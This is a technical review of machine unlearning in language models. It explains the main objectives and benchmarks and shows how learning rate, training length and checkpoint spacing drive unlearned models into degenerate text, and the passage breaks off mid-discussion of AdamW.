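# Learning rate, training length and checkpoint choice in language model unlearning: how they cause degenerate text and how to avoid it

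## What unlearning training changes and how the result is scored

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. For large language models, the data may be personal details that someone has a legal right to have deleted, copyrighted books, or technical knowledge that would help a person build a weapon. The cleanest remedy would be to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but this costs far too much for a large model. Researchers instead usually train the existing model a little further, with a loss function designed to remove the unwanted material. This can damage the model so that it stops giving the unwanted answers only because it no longer writes usable text at all. Whether that happens depends heavily on how large the updates are, how many there are, and which saved copy of the model the researcher keeps.

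### What goes into a run and what comes out

A run starts from the original model and two sets of text. The forget set holds the examples whose content the model should stop producing. The retain set holds examples on which the model's behaviour should stay as it was. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general problem as a sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

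Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response to it, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets. The forget loss $\ell_f$ shrinks as the model becomes less likely to give the response. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is typically the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the response. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) mentions the common alternative, the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the current model's predictions and the original's. The retain weight is $\lambda$, and when it is zero, nothing in the loss protects the rest of the model.

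An optimiser, nearly always AdamW, then lowers this sum by making small changes to the weights. Each change is a step, and one pass over the forget set is an epoch. The training program saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at given steps, so a run produces a sequence of models and someone has to choose one. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) plots each run as a path, with forgetting on one axis and general performance on the other. This path of scored checkpoints is the run's trajectory.

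Ideally, unlearning produces a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. On a small benchmark, researchers can train such a model on the retain set alone and compare the unlearned model against it. Outside benchmarks they rarely have this "retain model", because unlearning is meant to avoid the computation needed to train it.

### Five objectives

Most published methods differ in their forget loss. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code base for running and scoring unlearning methods, implements all five of the following.

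Gradient ascent (GA) is ordinary training in reverse. It lowers the probability of every forget response and has no floor at which it stops:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Gradient difference (GradDiff) does the same on the forget set while training normally on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

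Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They took a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and kept only the rejected half, with the forget responses in that role:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

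The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. NPO lowers each response's probability relative to what the original model gave it, and the gradient shrinks as the gap widens. The loss cannot fall below zero, and it moves the model away from its starting point far more slowly than GA does.

SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. Fan and colleagues argue that this comparison spreads the effort badly, because NPO goes on pushing down responses that the original model had barely memorised. SimNPO penalises the response's average log-probability per token directly, with a margin $\delta$ in place of the reference:

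$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \delta\right)\right]$$

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network instead of on output probabilities. At a chosen intermediate layer the model computes a vector $h_\theta$ for each token, its representation of the text so far. RMU drags these vectors towards one random direction $u$ on forget text and holds them where they were on retain text:

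$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\|h_\theta - c\,u\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\|h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2$$

The direction has to stay the same throughout training. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond forgetting* that using a new random vector at every step would pull the representations in nearly perpendicular directions, so they would end up about where they began.

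Two results reported under the same method name may come from quite different training. One possible difference is whether the loss includes a retain term. The NPO and SimNPO formulas above are forget losses only. Dorna and colleagues add a retain loss to both, while *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as a method without one. Dorna and colleagues also note that the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks had been using different formulations of NPO.

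### The settings someone has to choose

The objective leaves a few hyperparameters unspecified. The values below come from the original TOFU baselines and from a search that Dorna and colleagues ran on the same benchmark with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Setting | What it controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each weight update | $10^{-5}$ (Maini and colleagues); $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ for these methods (Dorna and colleagues) |
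| Epochs | Passes over the forget set | 5 (Maini and colleagues) |
| Batch size | Examples averaged into one step | 32 (both) |
| Retain weight $\lambda$ | Pull of the retain loss against the forget loss | 1 to 10 for GradDiff, 1 to 5 for NPO (Dorna and colleagues) |
| NPO's $\beta$ | How soon the push on an example fades | 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5 (Dorna and colleagues) |
| RMU's steering coefficient $c$ | Length of the random target vector | 1, 10 or 100 (Dorna and colleagues) |

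These runs are very short. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 question-answer pairs, which at a batch size of 32 takes twelve or thirteen steps per epoch and a little over sixty in five epochs. Its smallest has 40 pairs, so five epochs take ten steps or fewer. Step counts are therefore safer to compare than epoch counts. Maini and colleagues also raise the learning rate gradually over the first epoch (warm-up), so the earliest steps are smaller than the stated rate suggests.

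AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying the entire loss by ten has little effect. Changing $\lambda$ alters the balance between the two terms, which changes the direction the weights move.

NPO's $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO's gradient becomes that of GA as $\beta$ approaches zero, so a very small $\beta$ removes the protection NPO was designed to offer. SimNPO's $\beta$ is on a different scale because its loss averages over tokens. Dorna and colleagues try values of 3.5 and 4.5.

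For RMU, a sensible $c$ depends on the original length of the representation vectors at the chosen layer. Adaptive RMU, a variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), therefore sets the target's length as a multiple of the original vector's length. The choice of $c$ also affects text quality. Dang, Pham and colleagues derive that steering forget representations towards a random target lowers the model's confidence in its tokens, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies.

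Unlearning runs also differ in which weights they train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the original weights and train pairs of small matrices, and the product of each pair is added to one of the model's large matrices. This saves memory and limits the kinds of change a run can make. RMU commonly trains only weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

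### Benchmarks

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors do not exist, the model could only have learned about them from that fine-tuning, so training a retain model takes little compute. Maini and colleagues test for damage on data increasingly far from the forget set: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world.

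MUSE uses news articles and books. It tests whether the model still reproduces passages word for word, whether it still answers questions about them, and whether an outsider could detect that the model was trained on them.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests hazardous knowledge with 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be close to dangerous information without containing it. An off-the-shelf model learned this knowledge in its original training, not in a separate fine-tuning stage, so no retain model exists for comparison.

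### Scores

A forget score is any measure that rises as the model produces less of the forget set's content. Several of the raw measures fall instead, so they need to be inverted. A utility score measures how well the model performs on everything else.

ROUGE-L recall finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, possibly with gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. On forget questions, lower is better. The measure is crude because an answer can score high while getting the key fact wrong. One TOFU reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", and a reply that replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" still matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on the TOFU questions before it had any training on the authors and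 0.98 after fine-tuning, so zero is not the natural target for unlearning.

Extraction strength measures how much of the reference answer the model has to see before it completes the rest exactly. If $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens that suffices for an answer of length $|y|$, the score is $1 - k/|y|$. A model that needs five tokens out of twenty scores 0.75, and a lower score means more forgetting. To test which measures are reliable, Dorna and colleagues built sixty models, half with the forget set's facts in their training data and half without. A measure that separated the two halves perfectly would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. Extraction strength scored 0.92 and ROUGE 0.79. All sixty models came from ordinary fine-tuning, though, so the comparison doesn't include any unlearned models.

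TOFU's forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model with the retain model. For each forget question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one, with each probability adjusted for length. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' truth ratios. A high p-value means that the test detects no clear difference between the models, which counts as good forgetting; the usual threshold is 0.05. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B's p-value was about $2\times10^{-19}$ on the 10% forget set. The p-value also depends on the number of questions, so p-values from the 40-question and 400-question forget sets are not comparable. Dorna and colleagues use the name "truth ratio" for a different fraction, which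 rises with knowledge of the right answer.

Model utility, also from TOFU, is the harmonic mean of nine scores: answer probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio on each of the three sets outside the forget set. A single low score greatly reduces a harmonic mean. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an arithmetic mean of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of only 0.31.

Multiple-choice accuracy is the simplest score. It measures forgetting on WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%, and utility on MMLU, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects. When Dang, Nguyen and colleagues applied a close relative of RMU to the model Zephyr-7B, WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 25.6% and MMLU accuracy from 58.4% to 55.9%. Li and colleagues pair MMLU with MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation and so, unlike MMLU, requires the model to write.

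Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Researchers can measure the unlearned model's perplexity on good text, such as the retain set, and check whether it has risen. They can also have a second model that works normally score the unlearned model's output, and treat high perplexity as a sign of bad prose.

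### What degeneration looks like

Degeneration covers output that is empty, repetitive, garbled or otherwise unusable as text. Suppose the question is where a novelist grew up. Two invented replies show the common forms, first a repetition loop and then garbled text:

> She grew up near the river near the river near the river near the river

> She grewards (( Lind of 1 ofthe quarterly, spoon Lich in under 14 -ing

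A reply that stays fluent is not degenerate, even if it is wrong or only says "I don't know". Degenerate replies often start well. Maini and colleagues give an example from Llama-2-7B after two epochs of unlearning with a GradDiff-like method. The reply opens with a plausible remark about an author's series of books, then turns into "running running running".

The detector that takes the least compute counts repeated n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. In the river reply, 7 of the 13 three-word sequences have already occurred earlier in the sentence, far more than in normal prose. The garbled reply repeats none, so this detector misses it. Perplexity under a second model flags the garbled reply but can rate a loop as excellent, because the loop becomes easy to predict after a few rounds. Dorna and colleagues run a publicly available gibberish classifier over the model's replies to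 forget-set prompts and combine the result with model utility, which is built from nine numbers measured outside the forget set. Other researchers ask a second language model to judge each reply. Yüce and colleagues favour such semantic judging for deciding whether a reply still conveys the forgotten fact. A judge with different instructions can also grade readability, but it takes more compute and makes errors of its own. Applying a cut-off to any of these detectors gives a degraded share, the fraction of evaluated outputs that count as degenerate. Ordinary forget scores don't measure this share, and most of them improve when the text becomes degenerate.

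## How text quality collapses as training steps accumulate

Gradient ascent ruins a model when it runs too long, because its updates on an example do not weaken after the model has forgotten that example. NPO's updates shrink as the model forgets, so the same damage takes many more steps. Derivations support both claims, but only for classifiers far simpler than a language model. The measured trajectories are mostly consistent with both claims.

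### Why gradient ascent does not stop by itself

Zhang and colleagues start from a linear classifier. The input is a vector $x$, each class has its own weight vector, and a softmax turns the products of weights and input into probabilities. Let $y$ be the true class, $\theta_y$ its weight vector and $p$ the probability the classifier currently gives it. The gradient of the GA loss is then

$$\nabla_{\theta_y}\log p = (1-p)\,x$$

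A GA step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\theta_y$ by $-\eta(1-p)x$. An ordinary training step changes it by $+\eta(1-p)x$, which raises $p$ towards 1, so the factor $1-p$ shrinks towards zero and the example stops moving the weights. GA lowers $p$ towards 0, so the factor grows towards 1. For an answer memorised at $p = 0.98$, the factor is 0.02 at the start, 0.5 when $p$ reaches 0.5, and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. By then the answer is already forgotten, but every further step moves the weights by almost exactly $\eta x$, and the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps.

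NPO's gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight for each example. If $r$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, the weight is

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the first step $r = 1$ and $W = 1$, so NPO and GA begin identically. They separate as the response becomes less likely, at a rate that depends on $\beta$:

| Ratio $r$ | GA | NPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | NPO, $\beta = 0.5$ |
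|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $0.01$ | 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| $e^{-10}$ | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| $e^{-50}$ | 1 | 0.15 | 0.013 | below $10^{-10}$ |

A ratio of $e^{-50}$ is less extreme than it looks, because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole responses. A fifty-token response reaches this ratio when each token becomes about 2.7 times less likely. The same response reaches $r = 0.01$ when each token loses only about 9% of its probability, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the push is then still at three quarters of full strength. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because the response is scored as a whole, the push fades for every token once a few content words have become very unlikely. This includes the easy connecting words that a fluent sentence needs.

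Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about the resulting difference in speed. It concerns a logistic classifier with two classes, trained by plain gradient descent on the forget examples alone. The $n_f$ forget inputs must be linearly independent and nearly perpendicular to one another, the inputs and the initial weights must have bounded length, and for NPO the learning rate must not exceed 1. The theorem measures distance from the initial weights by how far the logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) have moved on the forget examples. Up to constants, the distance after $t$ steps is

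$$\text{GA:}\;\; \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n_f}} \qquad\qquad \text{NPO:}\;\; \sqrt{n_f}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{c\,\eta t}{n_f}\right)$$

Doubling the number of steps doubles the distance GA travels, but late in a run it adds only a fixed amount to the distance NPO travels. To travel as far as GA does in $t$ steps, NPO needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in $t$. NPO's distance still keeps growing, because the logarithm is unbounded. Both formulas depend on the learning rate and the number of steps only through their product $\eta t$, so a higher learning rate reaches the same point in fewer steps.

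Unlearning runs on language models break several of these assumptions. TOFU has twenty questions about each author, and the representations of questions about the same author are unlikely to be close to perpendicular. The runs also use AdamW, whose rescaling of updates probably cancels only part of the fading in NPO's weight. With the usual settings, AdamW estimates the gradient's size by averaging over roughly a thousand steps, so in a sixty-step run the large early gradients stay in the average and the small late ones still produce small updates.

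### Growth inside a deep network

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace GA's excessive unlearning to the identity $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, where dividing by $p$ puts more and more weight on tokens the model has already forgotten. The division keeps the gradient with respect to the logits from fading as $p$ falls, but cannot make it explode. With a softmax output, $\nabla p$ contains a factor of $p$ that cancels the division, so this gradient never exceeds $\sqrt 2$ in length. If gradients do explode, the cause must lie between the weights and the logits.

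*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) analyses the last layer of the network under gradient ascent (GA). GA raises the loss on the forget set, and that loss can only go to infinity if the logits grow without limit. Assuming that the logits do diverge, the paper proves that either the last layer's weights or their gradients must become arbitrarily large, though not necessarily both. The logits are the product of the last layer's weight matrix and the hidden vector that enters it, so if the hidden vector stays bounded, the weights must grow without limit. If the hidden vector does not stay bounded, the gradient for the weight matrix becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because it is the product of the hidden vector and a logit gradient that stays away from zero. A second theorem extends the instability to earlier layers.

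The proof is for a plain feed-forward network. Most current language models rescale the hidden vector to a controlled length before the output layer, and LoRA runs usually leave that layer frozen. When both are true, the logits cannot grow without limit, though they can still become very large.

Garg and colleagues tracked gradient norms in the feed-forward layers of Phi-1.5, a small model, while unlearning 10% of TOFU with GradDiff and rank-4 LoRA adapters. The norm reached $10^5$ within 1,000 iterations. They then passed the adapter's weights through a sine function, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1. The norm stayed between 10 and 100, and model utility remained stable while the baselines' utility collapsed.

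A second comparison, on GPT-Neo-1.3B and a benchmark of extractable training data, includes perplexity, a measure closer to text quality. It was 11.5 before unlearning. GradDiff with ordinary adapters raised it to 31.8, while the sine version ended at 10.9. This is fairly good evidence that unchecked growth causes the harm in LoRA runs. But GradDiff with all weights trained ended at 10.8 without any bound, so the growth is not inevitable. Also, 1,000 iterations is about sixteen times the length of a usual TOFU run.

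### Trajectories on TOFU

The TOFU benchmark plotted results over five epochs in 2024, and none of its GA-based baselines balanced forgetting and model utility satisfactorily when the forget set held 10% of the authors. Zhang and colleagues kept TOFU's learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batch size of 32, but ran GA and NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs. In their main illustration, they unlearn 5% of the authors, or 200 question-answer pairs, so ten epochs take between 60 and 70 steps.

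Under GA, model utility soon drops to zero, and forget quality drops too after a very brief improvement. Over the same steps, the KL divergence from the original model on TOFU's real-world questions climbs fast, after which the model's answers are gibberish. The sample answers come from versions of both methods with a retain loss added, so GradDiff's text broke down too.

Forget quality eventually falls, even though GA keeps making the forget responses less likely, because TOFU measures forget quality as similarity to the retain model, which still ranks possible answers about unfamiliar authors more or less sensibly. The score rises as GA moves the model towards the retain model's behaviour and falls as GA moves it past that point.

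NPO's forget quality rises to a plateau after several epochs. With a retain loss, NPO answers forget questions with wrong but well-formed sentences in the usual pattern of a TOFU answer, and answers other questions fluently and correctly. On the 10% forget set, Zhang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence from the original model on the forget questions. It grew very rapidly under GA and GradDiff, but much more slowly under NPO, where it levelled off. They conclude that a larger divergence on the forget set does not indicate better unlearning, although some earlier work had trained models to maximise it.

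NPO's plateau may be partly due to the learning rate, which falls linearly after the first epoch in these runs and so would shrink the updates towards the end whatever the loss did. GA collapses under the same schedule, so the comparison between the two methods is still valid, but these curves don't show that NPO would stay flat at a constant learning rate.

Wang and colleagues report results from the end of such runs. They trained Llama-2-7B for five epochs at the same learning rate with a batch size of 16, and added a KL penalty on retain data to every method. Because the number of epochs was fixed, a larger forget set meant more steps. The step counts below are calculated from the batch size. Retain extraction is extraction strength on the retain set, so here higher is better.

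| Authors removed | Steps | GA: model utility | GA: retain extraction | NPO: model utility | NPO: retain extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 12 to 15 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 5% | about 60 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 10% | about 125 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

After a dozen steps, GA has damaged the model but not destroyed it. After sixty, no measurable performance remains, despite the KL penalty. NPO's utility declines slowly, which fits the theory, but its retain extraction has fallen by four fifths after sixty steps. A model can still write good sentences and get many answers roughly right long after it has stopped reproducing the retain set's wording. The rows are the end points of separate runs with different forget sets, so they differ in more than the number of steps.

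### Which steps do the damage

To locate the damage within a run, Wang and colleagues define the G-effect. At each step they compute the gradient of the unlearning loss on the forget set and the gradient of the ordinary loss on some set of interest, and take the dot product:

$$e^{(t)} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(D;\theta^{(t)})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u(D_f;\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the unlearning loss and $\mathcal{R}(D;\theta)$ is the ordinary loss on the set $D$. A gradient-descent step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\mathcal{R}$ by approximately $-\eta\, e^{(t)}$. A negative G-effect therefore means the step raises the loss on $D$, which is intended for the forget set but harmful for all other data.

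Wang and colleagues computed this value for Llama-2-7B on the 5% forget set over about sixty steps, which is five epochs at their batch size and nearly the same number of steps as Zhang and colleagues' ten epochs. For GA, the value on the forget set falls from about zero to $-3.5\times10^5$. The value on the remaining data follows it closely in size and timing, so GA does roughly as much harm to the rest of the model as to its target. Both values are most extreme between steps 20 and 40 and then return to near zero, which Wang and colleagues caution against reading as recovery. The effects add up over the run, and most of the harm is done by step 40.

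The lack of much change after step 40 doesn't match the linear classifier, where the inputs are fixed and the push continues at full strength indefinitely. A deep network's hidden vectors change as it trains, and once the network is badly damaged, further steps may have little left to disrupt. Linear growth works better as an explanation of why GA runs past its target than as a description of the whole run.

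The damage is also far larger in the first third of the network than in the middle or later layers. Wang and colleagues take the early layers to hold general knowledge and the later ones context-specific knowledge, which would explain why the harm spreads so far beyond the forget set. The output layer is an exception, and its values stay large to the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that it keeps scaling the logits to lower a loss that has no lower bound. This is close to what Garg and colleagues' theorem predicts when the hidden vector stays bounded.

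For NPO the G-effect is much smaller and fades sooner, and a larger $\beta$ makes it fade sooner still. The average weight $W$ drops rapidly from 1 towards 0. Wang and colleagues find that, besides acting like early stopping, NPO's weighting tends to favour examples whose removal does little harm elsewhere, although it also gives sizeable weights to some whose removal does more harm. Without regularisation, none of the existing objectives they examined had a retain-side effect of zero, and even a small negative effect at every step adds up over a long run. Preference optimisation, which trains the model to give a substitute answer such as "I don't know", removed knowledge only in the early steps, and later steps could even help the model relearn it.

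These numbers are a better guide to when the harm happens than to how large it is, and a value of $-3.5\times10^5$ cannot be converted directly into lost utility. The approximation ignores the curvature of the loss, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their default training setup also clips gradients to a length of 1 and uses AdamW, so a gradient a thousand times longer does not produce a step a thousand times longer.

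### How much a retain term helps

Nothing opposes GA when it is used alone. Yin and colleagues use it as a counterexample in a study of fourteen other methods, and follow one run for 200 steps on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The loss on the retain set reached the hundreds within about ten steps. A model that guessed uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12 per token. If the logged figure is a per-token average, as training code normally reports, the model did far worse than random guessing because it had become extremely confident in wrong tokens, which requires very large gaps between logits.

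The ten-step figure can't be assumed to hold for other runs, because this run used one example per step at a fixed learning rate and started from a model already trained with another method, CRNPO. By Yin and colleagues' scores, that model retained most of the forget-set knowledge, so it was not obviously close to collapse when GA began.

GradDiff's forget loss also stays at full strength throughout training, but a retain loss counteracts it. Yin and colleagues measure where such runs end up by computing a margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, at the point in the answer where the model is least certain. The retain model's margin was −4.0, −4.2 and −4.9 at one, three and eight billion parameters. GradDiff ended well above it at the two smaller sizes, with margins of −2.3 and −1.6. At eight billion parameters it ended at −5.4, the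 only one of 42 combinations of method and size to fall below the retain model's margin. It did so by severely damaging the model, whose ROUGE on questions about real authors and world facts was 0.09 or less.

Yin and colleagues do not prove that the retain loss must outweigh the forget loss, and for GradDiff they say that they assume it. The forget gradient stays roughly constant in size, so unless the retain loss counteracts it strongly enough, the two losses can balance at any level of forgetting, even a disastrous one. Zhang and colleagues saw this assumption fail in a synthetic experiment with 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples. GA with a retain loss kept drifting further from the retrained model on retain data over 2,000 steps, even though they had chosen learning rates to keep training stable for that long. NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and then levelled off.

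NPO, whose gradient shrinks as the model forgets, works much better when combined with a retain loss. Zhang and colleagues used NPO with retain weights of 5 and 12 to remove 50% and 90% of the fictional authors in TOFU. At ten epochs these runs last about 600 and 1,100 steps, and both reached a forget quality above 0.05 with model utility above 0.55. The number of steps that destroys a model under GA evidently doesn't predict how many it can tolerate under a different loss. On the 10% forget set, raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved both utility and forget quality, while raising it further to 5 improved only utility. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the specific facts.

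A push that fades as a token becomes unlikely leaves some knowledge behind. Yin and colleagues argue that further epochs would not help, because methods of this kind have already reached a balance that more training leaves unchanged. Their remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a push that continues after the token has become unlikely. It cut average model utility across the fourteen methods from 0.27 to 0.11, even though it ran for only eighty single-example steps and included a penalty for drifting on general instructions.

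### Repeated removal requests

Model owners may receive removal requests one after another, and each request adds more training to a model that earlier requests have already changed. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on ten Project Gutenberg books, then removed the books one at a time, always starting from the latest unlearned model. After each removal, they measured general ability with MMLU and MT-Bench.

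With GA, GradDiff and task vectors, the model suddenly lost much of its general ability at particular unlearning requests. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the book, then subtracts the weight change from the model. On Mistral, GradDiff collapsed after the fourth request, and so many methods had failed by the sixth that Dou and colleagues stopped there. They ran all ten requests on Llama. The point of failure depended on the model as well as the method. Task vectors lasted nine requests on Llama, but Dou and colleagues leave them out of the Mistral comparison after the third because of collapse.

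NPO did not collapse on Mistral, but it hardly unlearned anything either. Its output overlapped with the books it was meant to forget almost as much as the untouched model's did, so its stability is weak evidence that NPO can handle a long series of requests. The logarithmic theorem doesn't settle this either, because it covers only a single forget set. Each new book starts with $r$ near 1, so the push returns to full strength. If successive requests move the weights in similar directions, the total drift could grow roughly in proportion to the number of requests, even though drift slows within each run.

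Restricting which weights can change appears to help. Dou and colleagues propose a task-vector method that updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the book to be forgotten. General ability still declined with each request, but less steeply than without that restriction. For every unlearning method they tested, text from an earlier book could return after a later request.

### How abrupt the collapse is

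Some of the abruptness comes from how the measures are calculated. Model utility is a harmonic mean of nine scores, so it falls to zero as soon as any one of them does. Forget quality is a p-value, and with several hundred questions, a moderate shift between two distributions can lower it by many orders of magnitude. Loss and KL divergence change more smoothly, so when they also shoot up within a few steps, as in the GA runs, the collapse itself is fast. NPO degrades the model more gradually, and the damage appears in retain extraction well before model utility falls much.

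A measure can also fail to detect the collapse. In Yin and colleagues' results for the one-billion-parameter model, a method called PDU ended with a margin of −1.1, well within the range of the other methods, even though its model utility was 0.000.

The spacing of checkpoints matters at least as much. On the 1% forget set, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the model after every step and found that GA and GradDiff reached their best forget quality at the sixth step, then deteriorated drastically. On the larger forget sets, they evaluated once per epoch (every six or seven steps for the 5% set and every twelve or thirteen for the 10% set) and never measured a forget quality above 0.05 for GA-based methods. A peak as narrow as the one on the 1% set could easily fall between two of these evaluations, so the runs may have produced better models that were not evaluated.

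Widely spaced checkpoints also show little of the worst part of a run. In Wang and colleagues' setup, an epoch on the 5% set is about twelve steps, so there are only two epoch boundaries between steps 20 and 40. Saving once per epoch would produce a lightly damaged model, one or two from the middle of the decline, and then a ruined one. In the sequential experiment, the checkpoints are a whole request apart, so a loss of ability that looks sudden from one book to the next may have built up over all the steps spent on that book.

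Zhang and colleagues' curves are means over five random seeds, so they could show a gradual decline even if text quality in each run dropped sharply at a slightly different step.

These studies track text quality less closely than their other measures. They mostly provide sample answers, though Dou and colleagues' experiment also includes one MT-Bench score per request. Since degenerate replies often start well, the damage may first shorten the usable part of each reply and only later spoil the opening words. If so, how much degradation an evaluator finds would depend on the maximum reply length, and a test that stops after a few tokens would detect the collapse late.

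## Setting the learning rate and the number of steps

The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far a run can move the model's weights. If the limit is too low, the forget set's content stays in place, and if it is too high, the model can collapse. The usable range between these limits can be narrow. In one sweep on a mathematics model, described below, raising the learning rate by 40% turned partial forgetting into near-total failure.

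### How the two settings combine

Under plain gradient descent, step $t$ changes the weights by $-\eta_t g_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that step and $g_t$ is the gradient of the whole loss. After $T$ steps the weights have moved by

$$\theta_T-\theta_0=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,g_t, \qquad \|\theta_T-\theta_0\|\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,\|g_t\|$$

The distance equals the sum on the right only if every gradient points the same way. How far the weights move depends on the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the number of steps. If the gradient of the loss shrinks during training, each step at a given learning rate moves the weights less.

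AdamW removes much of the gradient's size from this account. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, delete the moving averages and the weight decay from AdamW's formula, which leaves each weight's gradient divided by its own absolute value:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{g_t^2}}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$$

This is sign descent, in which every weight moves up or down by exactly $\eta_t$, regardless of the size of its gradient. Real AdamW does almost exactly this at the first step, when its averages include no earlier gradients. Later steps are usually smaller, because a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign has an average gradient near zero.

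Under sign descent, no weight can end up further from its starting value than the sum of the rates. With the usual schedule of first-epoch warm-up and linear decay to zero,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\eta_{\text{peak}}\,T$$

Choi and colleagues use this schedule for ten epochs on TOFU. Removing 10% of TOFU's authors from their one-billion-parameter model takes about 125 steps, so at a peak rate of $10^{-5}$ no weight can move more than about 0.0006. In a three-epoch run with this schedule, the first epoch accounts for a third of the sum of the learning rates, the second for half and the third for a sixth.

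The sum of the learning rates limits how far the weights can move, but the same amount of movement can do very different amounts of damage. To a first approximation, a sign-descent step changes the loss by $\eta_t$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Where the loss is steep, a step of the usual size changes the model's predictions much more. A run can therefore collapse suddenly even if its steps are all about the same size.

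### Whether AdamW weakens losses that fade

Pure sign descent would remove the protection that NPO and SimNPO get from their shrinking gradients, because it ignores gradient size. AdamW removes only part of that protection, and how much depends on the length of the run.

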